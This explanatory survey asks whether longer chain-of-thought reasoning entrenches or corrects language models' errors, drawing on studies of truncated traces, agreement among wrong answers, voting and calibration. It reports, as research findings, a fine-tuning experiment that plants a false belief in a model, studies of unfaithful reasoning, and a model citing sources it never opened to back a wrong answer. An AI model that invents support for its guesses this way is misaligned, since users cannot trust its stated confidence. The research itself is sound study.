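# Does longer reasoning entrench a language model's biases or correct them?

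## What extended reasoning is and what entrenching a bias would mean

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a long passage of working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the approach famous, and the leading developers now sell models with a setting for how much working to do. More working often leads to better judgment, as users tend to assume, but a model can also use the extra text to argue for the answer it leaned towards at the start, which makes the answer firmer but no more likely to be right.

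### From question to trace to answer

The best-documented reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1, because its developer, DeepSeek, published the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and lets users read its reasoning traces. OpenAI did neither for o1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1 was trained. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model, which attempted problems while training strengthened the behaviour that earned a reward. For the early version, R1-Zero, the reward depended on the accuracy of the answer and the format of the response, so a change of mind was rewarded only if it led to the right answer. Responses grew longer as training went on, and the model began to reconsider things it had already written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". In its traces, the finished R1 typically sets out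 the problem, works through to a provisional answer, goes over the problem again, sometimes many times, and then commits to an answer.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, write this process as x → z → y, where x is the question, z the trace and y the answer. Chance enters at both arrows. For every token the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the software picks one at random in line with those probabilities; a setting known as temperature controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest. One different token near the beginning can send the whole trace down another route. So ten runs of the same question through the same model can give ten traces and several different answers. If π stands for the model, the probability of a particular answer is an average over all the traces it might have written:

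P(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

To tell whether reasoning entrenches or corrects a bias, we need to know how many answers share the probability in this distribution and how much of it the right answer gets.

### Four things that studies call "more thinking"

Some experiments switch reasoning on in a model that can also answer directly. In a same-weights comparison, only the reasoning setting differs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3, an open model family in which a single flag turns the thinking mode on or off. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that lacks the feature is much less informative, because the two usually also differ in training data and size. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of astronomical classification, left the pair Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its on-off comparison for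 this reason.

Other experiments raise the budget of a model that is already reasoning, through a token limit or an effort setting such as low, medium or high. Models do not always use the whole budget. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, capped some of their methods at two or four times the budget for a single answer, and also reported the tokens actually used, because a run may stop early. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length of the resulting reasoning. A flat result after a budget increase may therefore mean that extra reasoning had no effect or that the model did hardly any extra reasoning, and distinguishing the two requires knowing how many tokens it used.

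Researchers can also sort a model's traces by length afterwards, without controlling their length. Gema and colleagues ranked five responses to each question by length. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split the samples for each question at the median length. Sorting within a question matters because length partly reflects difficulty across questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that the number of tokens the open model GPT-OSS-20B spent on an item correlated, at about 0.3, with the time people took over it. Even within one question, the researchers didn't assign the lengths, so a trace may be long because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

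The most intrusive method is forced continuation, in which the experimenter blocks the marker that ends the trace and inserts "Wait" so that the model keeps reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues did this repeatedly to three small open models on mathematics problems. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The last result is far from normal use, because the model would have stopped much earlier on its own.

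Results from one of these methods may not hold for another, and sometimes they are opposite. Hägele and colleagues found that when a model's traces happened to run long, a larger share of its error came from inconsistency between samples, but when they raised the budget, that share fell slightly for most of their models. Gema and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 trivial counting questions padded with five irrelevant pieces of mathematics. When the model chose its own reasoning length, accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest. There was no comparable drop when the prompt set the budget.

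In current models, too, the measured effect of reasoning can depend on which effort settings are compared. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested the model on unfamiliar turn-based games at six effort settings. It scored 35.2% with effort at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". Reasoning therefore appears to hurt if only "none" and "low" are compared, but to help a great deal if "low" is compared with "max". The scores also depended on the testing software. In these runs, the model could carry forward only its own notes from turn to turn. With software that also preserved its reasoning between turns, every setting scored above 96% and the dip at "low" disappeared.

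All four methods concern the length of a single trace. A model can also produce several separate traces, each starting from the question alone, and a rule then picks among their answers. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. Producing more traces is not interchangeable with producing a longer one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long chains of simple steps and found that a majority vote over many short answers from a Gemma 3 model gained little, while a written chain of thought with the same number of tokens gained a lot. The paper notes that voting is much more competitive in mathematics. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a limit of voting: on a problem the model is unlikely to solve, it may take an enormous number of samples to get even one right answer.

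### Accuracy, self-consistency, bias and variance

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Self-consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Its simplest measure is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. (Many papers also use the term for the majority vote itself.) Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so people are tempted to substitute self-consistency, which requires only the samples.

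Suppose a question has the right answer 24 and a model answers it ten times.

| Ten samples | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered: 24, 24, 24, 18, 18, 12, 20, 30, 36, 48 | 30% | 30% | 24 (right) |
| Unanimous: 24 every time | 100% | 100% | 24 (right) |
| Unanimous: 18 every time | 0% | 100% | 18 (wrong) |
| Split: 18 six times, 24 four times | 40% | 60% | 18 (wrong) |

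Without the answer key, ten answers of 24 look as trustworthy as ten answers of 18. In the scattered case, most samples are wrong, but the vote still picks the right answer because the wrong answers differ from one another and the right one is the most common. In the split case, the model is more accurate per sample and more consistent, but the vote fails because the errors all give the same wrong answer.

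Bias and variance put this into general terms. Bias is systematic error, the part that remains after averaging many answers from the same model. Variance is the part that comes from the answers differing between samples. In statistics textbooks the averaging usually runs over many retrained copies of a model; Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model fixed and run it repeatedly on the same task, which suits the question here. For squared error the relation is

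error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model estimates a quantity whose true value is 100, and its estimates average 110 with a standard deviation of 5. Its mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125. If longer reasoning reduces the standard deviation to 1 but leaves the average unchanged, the error falls to 10² + 1² = 101. The estimates vary much less but are only a little more accurate. The share of the error that is variance, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, falls from 20% to about 1%.

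Averaging over more samples reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged, while the bias did not change. A majority vote can likewise reduce the effect of scattered answers, but it cannot correct the model that answers 18 every time.

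In studies of judgment, "bias" more narrowly means a systematic shift caused by an irrelevant detail, as when an essay's grade changes with the name at the top. Averaging over repeated samples does not remove this kind of error either.

### The entrenchment claim

To say that reasoning entrenches a bias is to say three things, and any of them could turn out false while the others hold.

If longer reasoning entrenches a bias, one expected effect is that answers concentrate. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, more reasoning should lead it to give fewer distinct answers, or to give one of them more often. If the answers spread out instead, as they do under some kinds of longer reasoning, the claim fails.

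Concentration alone is not a fault, though, because a model that has worked out the right answer should settle on it. Reasoning entrenches a bias only if it also makes the answer the model already leaned towards more likely, whether or not that answer is right. The most informative cases are therefore the questions a model still gets wrong. Althoubi studied these using the collision index, the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical.

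Finally, the favoured answer has to be particular to the model. If every model family gives the same wrong answer, the cause may be a misleading question, a mistake in the answer key or an error common in everyone's training text. An idiosyncratic bias appears in one family and is mostly absent from others, as if that model had its own attractor, an end state it keeps returning to from different starting points. Experimenters can't test for this by resampling one model, because they need other models for comparison.

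The practical worry is that an entrenched model cannot correct itself by reasoning further. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions, starting from a majority vote over 16 responses. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16, and further reasoning by the same model rarely overturned the result. Running computer programs did better, and corrected more errors than it introduced. These results are consistent with entrenchment, but also with plain inability, since a model that cannot solve a problem will not produce the right answer however long it reasons. To tell the two apart, one needs to know what the model would have answered with less reasoning, and whether it was then less settled on its mistake.

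### The claim that reasoning corrects errors

On the rival view, the trace helps the model reach a better answer by giving it room to work through intermediate steps, check them, and drop a bad start. There is strong evidence for this in the scores DeepSeek publishes for its V4 models with thinking off and at two levels of effort. On problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the smaller model, V4-Flash, scored 40.8% without thinking and 91.9% with thinking at "High". The model could not have gained that much by repeating the same wrong answers more firmly.

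The gain depends on the task and on whether thinking is being turned on or raised to "Max". Turning thinking on raised the larger V4-Pro's score on the hardest subset of GPQA from 72.9% to 89.1%, and "Max" added one more point. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, turning thinking on raised the score only from 45.0% to 46.2%, while "Max" raised it further to 57.9%.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) offers some evidence on how models correct themselves. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often as instruct models, which answer without a long trace. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruct models recovered more often. To recover, a model presumably needs something in the problem to check its work against, which a calculation provides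 more readily than a hunch.

Correction also seems likely because of a familiar picture of the human mind, in which fast, automatic System 1 thinking makes the first guess and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking can override it. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to language models. Developers invite the comparison too. DeepSeek, for example, describes V4's non-thinking mode as "Fast, intuitive responses" and its "High" mode as "Deliberate logical analysis".

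Reasoning can correct a model on some questions and entrench its biases on others. In Althoubi's tests, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 84.4% to 94.8%, with the same weights, but its remaining wrong answers matched one another more often than before. A rise in average accuracy is therefore not evidence against entrenchment on the problems the model still gets wrong.

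## How an early guess shapes the rest of a reasoning trace

When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word, counts three, then writes "Wait" and suggests it may have made a mistake. Without reasoning, it tends to answer two. Dang, Li and colleagues argue in *The First Impression Problem* (2026) that the model keeps checking its correct count because the count disagrees with a guess it formed on reading the question. A trace can then drop the guess, return to it, or add reasons for it. To see which happens, researchers need to know what the model would have answered at points where it had not yet given an answer.

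### Cutting a trace short

The standard way to track a model's answer through a trace is prefix truncation. The experimenter lets the model write its whole trace, then cuts the trace at some point. The model gets the question again with only the text before the cut and must answer immediately. Repeating this with cuts at many points shows how the answer developed, and cutting before any reasoning gives the first guess.

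Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the method, which they called "early answering", to test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer or merely followed a conclusion it had already reached. They cut off a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's reasoning after each sentence and counted how often the early answer matched the final one. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The chains averaged only four sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's traces of thousands of tokens.

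Early commitment is not necessarily a fault. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so reasoning had little room to improve its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that larger models may already hold in their weights the knowledge that a chain of thought would spell out.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) studied five open reasoning models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. They cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and measured the probability the model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, the models scored between 31% and 42% with no reasoning and between 49% and 73% with the full trace. Accuracy rose most steeply in the last two-fifths of the trace,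 so the models cannot have settled every answer when they read the question.

Most of the gain came from the content of the trace. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with random tokens of the same length, accuracy changed by at most about four points. A trace from a different question left accuracy about the same or lowered it, by as much as 18 points. The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled added 0.3 to 10.8 points, while the intact trace added 18 to 33.

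Even so, models sometimes settle on an answer early. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) measured a model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step. Confidence was often high from the start when the model was taking a shortcut, and rose more gradually when the steps contributed to the answer. This pattern could help detect shortcuts, but no method of estimating confidence did so consistently in every setting, and the models' own reports of confidence were highly unreliable.

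### When the guess and the working disagree

Dang and colleagues measured first guesses by having each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning. The guesses were mostly poor. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right on 3.3% of problems, compared with 76.7% with reasoning. They then split the questions in half by how much the guesses differed from the model's reasoned answer. Across three models and three sets of questions, reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where they differed more.

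The models wrote almost the same amount before first reaching an answer whether that guess was close or far off. The extra text came afterwards, as they went back over their work. This suggests that the link between bad guesses and long traces isn't simply due to hard questions producing both.

Two experiments tested whether the disagreement causes the extra reasoning. Both used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on R1's output. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the model's context once it reached its first answer, so it could no longer refer to the text that had prompted the guess. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 54% shorter, depending on the dataset. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on harder tasks. On the 2025 AIME, it rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. One objection is that deleting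 the question also prevents legitimate checking, because the model can't reread the problem.

The other experiment avoids this objection by changing the model's guess while keeping the question the same. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave an answer to a letter-counting question, then asked that question. For comparison, they trained on statements about other questions. Where the model's guesses had been close to its reasoned answer, planting a false answer lengthened the average response from 356 tokens to 455 and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Where the guesses had been far off, planting the correct answer shortened the average response from 601 tokens to 412 and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

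A planted false belief lowered the model's accuracy by six points even after it had reasoned at length, so a first guess can affect the final answer. But the model still got more than four in five of those questions right, so its reasoning usually overrode the belief. This was one fairly small model counting letters, and a false belief may be much harder to override when the model can't check the answer by counting.

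Dang and colleagues suggest that a guess the model never wrote down can survive a long derivation because the model revives it by attending to the question again. They looked at attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. As the model was about to produce a word such as "wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. In extreme cases, the model repeated the same passage until it reached its length limit and never gave an answer. Its early guesses on those questions were right only 4.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% overall.

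Trace length is therefore a poor guide to what reasoning does. Long traces come disproportionately from questions on which the guess and the derivation disagree, and the model is more likely to get those questions wrong anyway. Ballon and colleagues found that accuracy fell from the shortest traces to the longest in every model they tested, and they attribute this mostly to question difficulty. This selection effect would also fit the counting experiment by Gema and colleagues, in which longer traces did worse only when the length was left to R1. Showing that the reasoning caused an error requires changing the amount of reasoning, or cutting the trace to find the point where the answer went wrong.

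### How a wrong guess gathers support

A model can't check a half-remembered date the way it can recount the letters in a word. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to outside sources, and told most of them to answer only if they were sure. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B had to name the year a scientist received an honour. At low reasoning effort, it went through a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a web page it could not open, wrote that it was fairly sure, and gave the wrong year.

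Zhao and colleagues also located the model's wrong final answers within its traces. On SimpleQA, the question set that SimpleQA-Verified refines, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The model also repeated the wrong answer more often at high effort, frequently alongside invented details. The researchers call this confirmation bias.

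"Earlier" here means earlier as a share of the trace. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later when counted in tokens, for example 138 tokens into a trace of 800 rather than 46 tokens into a trace of 100. The part of the trace after the answer first appeared grew from a little over half to more than four-fifths. The model could have used this much longer stretch to refute its answer, but in these cases it used it to support the answer.

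The two sets of errors also come from partly different questions. On SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors that GPT-OSS-20B made at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, so extra effort rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. It looks as if the model already had a tentative guess at low effort and became more confident in it with more reasoning, but proving this would require forcing an answer at low effort and checking whether it matches the high-effort answer.

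Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reasoning can't rescue a model that lacks the fact. Let c be the question, A the true answer, M the trained model and R its response. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the trace, the response can't reveal more about the truth than the trained model already contains. If the model knows next to nothing about the answer and longer reasoning makes it attempt more questions, its errors go up. A search tool lifts this limit. With one, GPT-5 mini improved from 41.2% to 53.0% on hard research questions as it reasoned more, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than ten points.

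The same paper also contains strong counterevidence. Most models became more accurate when thinking was turned on, which is a different change from raising the effort of a model that is already thinking. FRAMES, in the last column, contains questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | SimpleQA: right, thinking off → on | SimpleQA: wrong, off → on | FRAMES: right, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
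| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 22.0% → 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 50.4% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 8.3% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8.6% → 18.3% |

(For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal effort setting.) These gains took roughly 200 to 1,000 reasoning tokens. A short trace seems to bring out most of what a model knows and leave little for further reasoning to add. The length needed varies, though. DeepSeek's V4-Pro made most of its gain on SimpleQA-Verified only at the "Max" setting.

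### Confidence along the trace

Ballon and colleagues found that models' confidence rose during reasoning whether their answers were right or wrong, so growing confidence does not by itself show that a model is getting closer to the truth. Partway through a trace on GPQA Diamond, the models gave their right answers probabilities 5 to 15 points higher than their wrong ones. By the end, that difference had nearly vanished for most of the models, so final confidence was worse than earlier confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones.

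A likely reason is that the model largely copies its final answer from a conclusion already written in the trace. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, found that confidence rose with the number of times the final answer had appeared in the trace. Confidence was lower for longer traces, which suggests that repetition matters more than length.

Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested four reasoning models in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025). The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong, and they grew more overconfident at higher reasoning effort, especially on the questions they got wrong. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), cited by Althoubi,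 use their paper's title to report the same pattern for multiple-choice questions.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict experts' confidence in their own scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, the model's estimates were 6 points too high on average without reasoning. With a reasoning budget of 384 tokens, this systematic error in judging evidence more than tripled, to 21.3 points.

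*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal account of how a model's confidence could rise without its accuracy rising. In this account, the trace starts from a hypothesis h₀ and never abandons it. Every later token depends on h₀, so the model tends to write text that agrees with it, and its confidence grows with the amount of agreeing text. Its chance of being right remains the probability that h₀ is correct. This would be pure entrenchment, but the paper assumes that the hypothesis stays fixed and does not measure whether it does. The gains that Ballon and colleagues recorded between the first guess and the final answer show that models often abandon h₀. The account may still describe the questions on which a model is wrong from beginning to end.

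Longer reasoning can also make models less overconfident, as *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found on tasks with several valid solutions. Models that reasoned longer also became less confident as the tasks got harder, while models using short chains of thought stayed confident and missed more solutions. This may be because each further solution a model finds is evidence that it has not found them all, while a question with one answer provides no such evidence.

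### Leaving a right answer and repairing a wrong one

Truncation also shows how often reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When Ballon and colleagues compared the models' guesses before any reasoning with their answers after the full trace, this happened on 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broader exam-style test. Since overall accuracy rose by at least 18 points, corrections must have outnumbered these losses by more than two and a half to one.

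Losses look more common if one also counts right answers that appear only in the middle of a trace. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut traces at every line break. Qwen3 reached the correct answer at some point but ended on a wrong one in 22% of GPQA questions and 33% of problems from the 2025 AIME. If it had stopped at the first correct answer, its AIME score would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%, but nobody can apply that rule without knowing the correct answer.

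Some of these temporary correct answers must be luck. A model guessing at random among four options, independently at each of ten cuts, would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Real answers at neighbouring cuts are far from independent, so luck has a smaller effect than this, but the effect grows with the number of cuts. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, models lost correct answers more than twice as often on free-form questions, where lucky guesses are less likely. This weakens the luck explanation, though the free-form questions may also have been harder.

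A LessWrong post, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, tested whether the losses are repeatable. Google's Gemma 4-12b-it lost a correct answer on 14.9% of 1,198 questions. When the author reran those questions from the start, the model lost the answer again on 46.8%, far more often than on comparison questions. In about a quarter of the reruns, it did so after giving the correct answer a probability above 0.9, which is hard to explain as guessing. The author concedes that the lower-confidence cases may just be hard questions on which the model guesses every time.

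Caldarella and colleagues tested whether a model could avoid these losses by stopping once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which the model lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model can hold a wrong answer for several steps and later correct it, so stopping early can prevent corrections as well as losses.

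Losing a right answer counts as entrenchment only if the model returns to the answer it first leaned towards, and these tallies do not separate such returns from drift to a new answer. A more direct test is to give a model a wrong start and see whether it recovers. Ballon and colleagues did this by giving one model part of another model's trace that had gone wrong. On GPQA Diamond, when the new model had to answer at once, it repeated the wrong answer 28–51% of the time after seeing a fifth of the trace and 50–66% of the time after seeing four-fifths. When it could keep reasoning first, those ranges fell to 15–33% and 30–57%. Further reasoning made the model less likely to repeat the wrong answer, but less so when it had seen more of the trace. Part of that difference is due to selection, because a question that the original model still had wrong four-fifths of the way through is likely to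 be hard.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early attempts to make models correct themselves went badly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than the reverse.

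Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% this way because the procedure stopped before the model could change a right answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The failure was closer to instability than to entrenchment, and the request for a review may itself have pushed the models towards a different answer.

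Today's reasoning models revise their work without being asked. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports self-correction in about 21–55% of responses from thinking models and 3–15% of responses from comparable models without reasoning training. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, the thinking version's traces were right 27 percentage points more often when they included a self-correction. The difference was 8 points for the other version. Merely expressing uncertainty made almost no difference in the thinking version.

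The comparison doesn't prove that the corrections produced the right answers. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces, which may have influenced its labels, and the models in the study had at most 9 billion parameters. Still, the result differs markedly from 2023, when asking models to review their answers made every model that Huang and colleagues tested less accurate.

Having a model review a finished trace does not reliably improve its calibration. Mei and colleagues gave models an earlier trace, asked them to look for flaws in it, and then asked again how confident they were in its answer. Calibration improved for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

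## Why wrong answers agree more often when reasoning is switched on

How well majority voting works depends on whether a second attempt at a question would end in the same wrong answer as the first. Cutting a trace short doesn't reveal this, because it only shows how a model arrived at one wrong answer.

Voting can help a lot when wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. If reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often, voting should help less.

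### The collision index

Althoubi's collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, comes from counting pairs. If n of a model's samples are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

The index divides the number of matching pairs of wrong answers by the total number of pairs of wrong answers. Althoubi averages it over the questions with at least two wrong answers, since it can't be calculated for the others.

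Suppose the right answer is 24 and a model gives it in two of eight samples.

| The six wrong answers | Collision index | Most common answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 20, 30, 36, 48 | 0 | 24, with two votes | Right |
| 18 four times, 12, 30 | (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4 | 18, with four votes | Wrong |
| 18 six times | 1 | 18, with six votes | Wrong |

Accuracy is 25% in every row, but the vote succeeds only in the first.

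### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Althoubi tested Qwen3 at two sizes, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, with the thinking mode on and off. The 1,171 questions came from five benchmarks. MATH-500 and the American competitions AIME and AMC are mathematics sets with open-ended answers, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with four and ten options. Each Qwen3 model answered every question eight times in each mode. For comparison, four models from other families also answered every question eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

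The table gives the average collision index with reasoning off and then on. The "Matched" columns cover only the questions the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

| Benchmark | 8B, all | 32B, all | 8B, matched | 32B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.374 → 0.457 | 0.297 → 0.453 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.130 → 0.263 | 0.099 → 0.193 |
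| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 0.139 → 0.274 | Too few questions |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.642 → 0.771 | 0.649 → 0.746 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.620 → 0.744 | 0.678 → 0.766 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in a thousand tries. But they aren't fully independent, because each model appears in five of them and both models answered the same questions. Althoubi therefore relies mainly on the simpler result that two models of different sizes each showed a rise on all five benchmarks.

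The matched columns address a selection problem. Reasoning corrects many errors, so the questions that still have two wrong answers are fewer and probably harder. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such questions with reasoning off and 25 with it on. If hard questions tend to produce one particular mistake, the average could rise without any change in how the model errs on a given question. On matched questions, the index still rose in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124. Althoubi dropped a tenth comparison, which had shown by far the largest rise, because only seven questions qualified and the minimum set in advance was ten.

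On the open-ended mathematics sets, the models also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning on, between 0.43 and 0.65 times as many as with it off. This is weaker evidence of concentration than the index, because a model that makes fewer errors will usually produce fewer distinct answers anyway. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model failed on about 170 of its 4,000 samples with reasoning on and about 620 with it off.

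The multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty, since the model chose among the same four or ten options in both modes. On GPQA Diamond, random guessing among the three wrong options would give an index of about 0.33. Qwen3-8B scored 0.650 without reasoning, so its errors were already far from random. To illustrate the change from 0.65 to 0.77, if the model's errors on a question fell on just two options, the more popular one would take about 77% of them at the lower index and about 87% at the higher.

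### Why voting loses little overall

At first sight, voting appears to help reasoning models less, as one might expect. On MATH-500, taking a vote over eight samples instead of using a single sample raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the four models in Althoubi's study that answered without reasoning, but by only 1.1 points for the four that reasoned. An earlier version of the paper reported this threefold difference as a finding.

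The comparison misleads because the reasoning models had much less room to improve. A model that is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points. Althoubi corrected for this by dividing each gain by the available headroom:

share of headroom captured = (accuracy with eight samples − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one)

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.4%, which is 1.6 of a possible 5.2 points, or 31%. With reasoning off, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, which is 5.0 of a possible 15.6 points, or 32%. Across the eight models, the average share of the possible gain was 25.0% with reasoning and 24.9% without. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models achieved a larger share of the possible gain, 16.3% against 9.1%.

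Agreement among wrong answers does so little harm because reasoning also leaves fewer questions that the vote could get wrong. The vote is right whenever most samples are right, so agreement among errors can matter only when fewer than half are right. Althoubi calls the share of such questions the "danger zone". Turning reasoning on shrank it from an average of 36.9% of questions to 13.6%, a factor of about 2.7. It shrank in all ten comparisons, most on AMC for the 32B model (6.5-fold) and least on GPQA Diamond for the 8B model (1.4-fold). The zone includes questions with no right samples, which voting can't get right, so the share of questions where scattered errors could make the vote right is even smaller.

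When at least one sample is right but most are wrong, voting probably does work less well with reasoning on. On such questions, the vote recovered the right answer 6.7% of the time for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Both differences fit the collision results, but the models got so few questions mostly wrong with reasoning on that chance could explain the pattern.

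For a user deciding whether to switch reasoning on, the increased agreement among wrong answers matters much less than the gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, a single answer from Qwen3-8B with reasoning was right more often than a vote over eight answers without it, and used about 5,300 tokens on average, compared with about 9,600 for the vote.

On some tests, voting has even less room to improve newer models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that sampling five responses per question from eight reasoning models had no meaningful effect on their performance on the American law-school admission test. With a single response per question, five of the eight already got at least 97% of 1,037 past questions right.

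### Questions on which voting hurts

Voting across samples can raise a model's average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models without reasoning training, then compared the chance that a single sample was right with the chance that the vote was right on each question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

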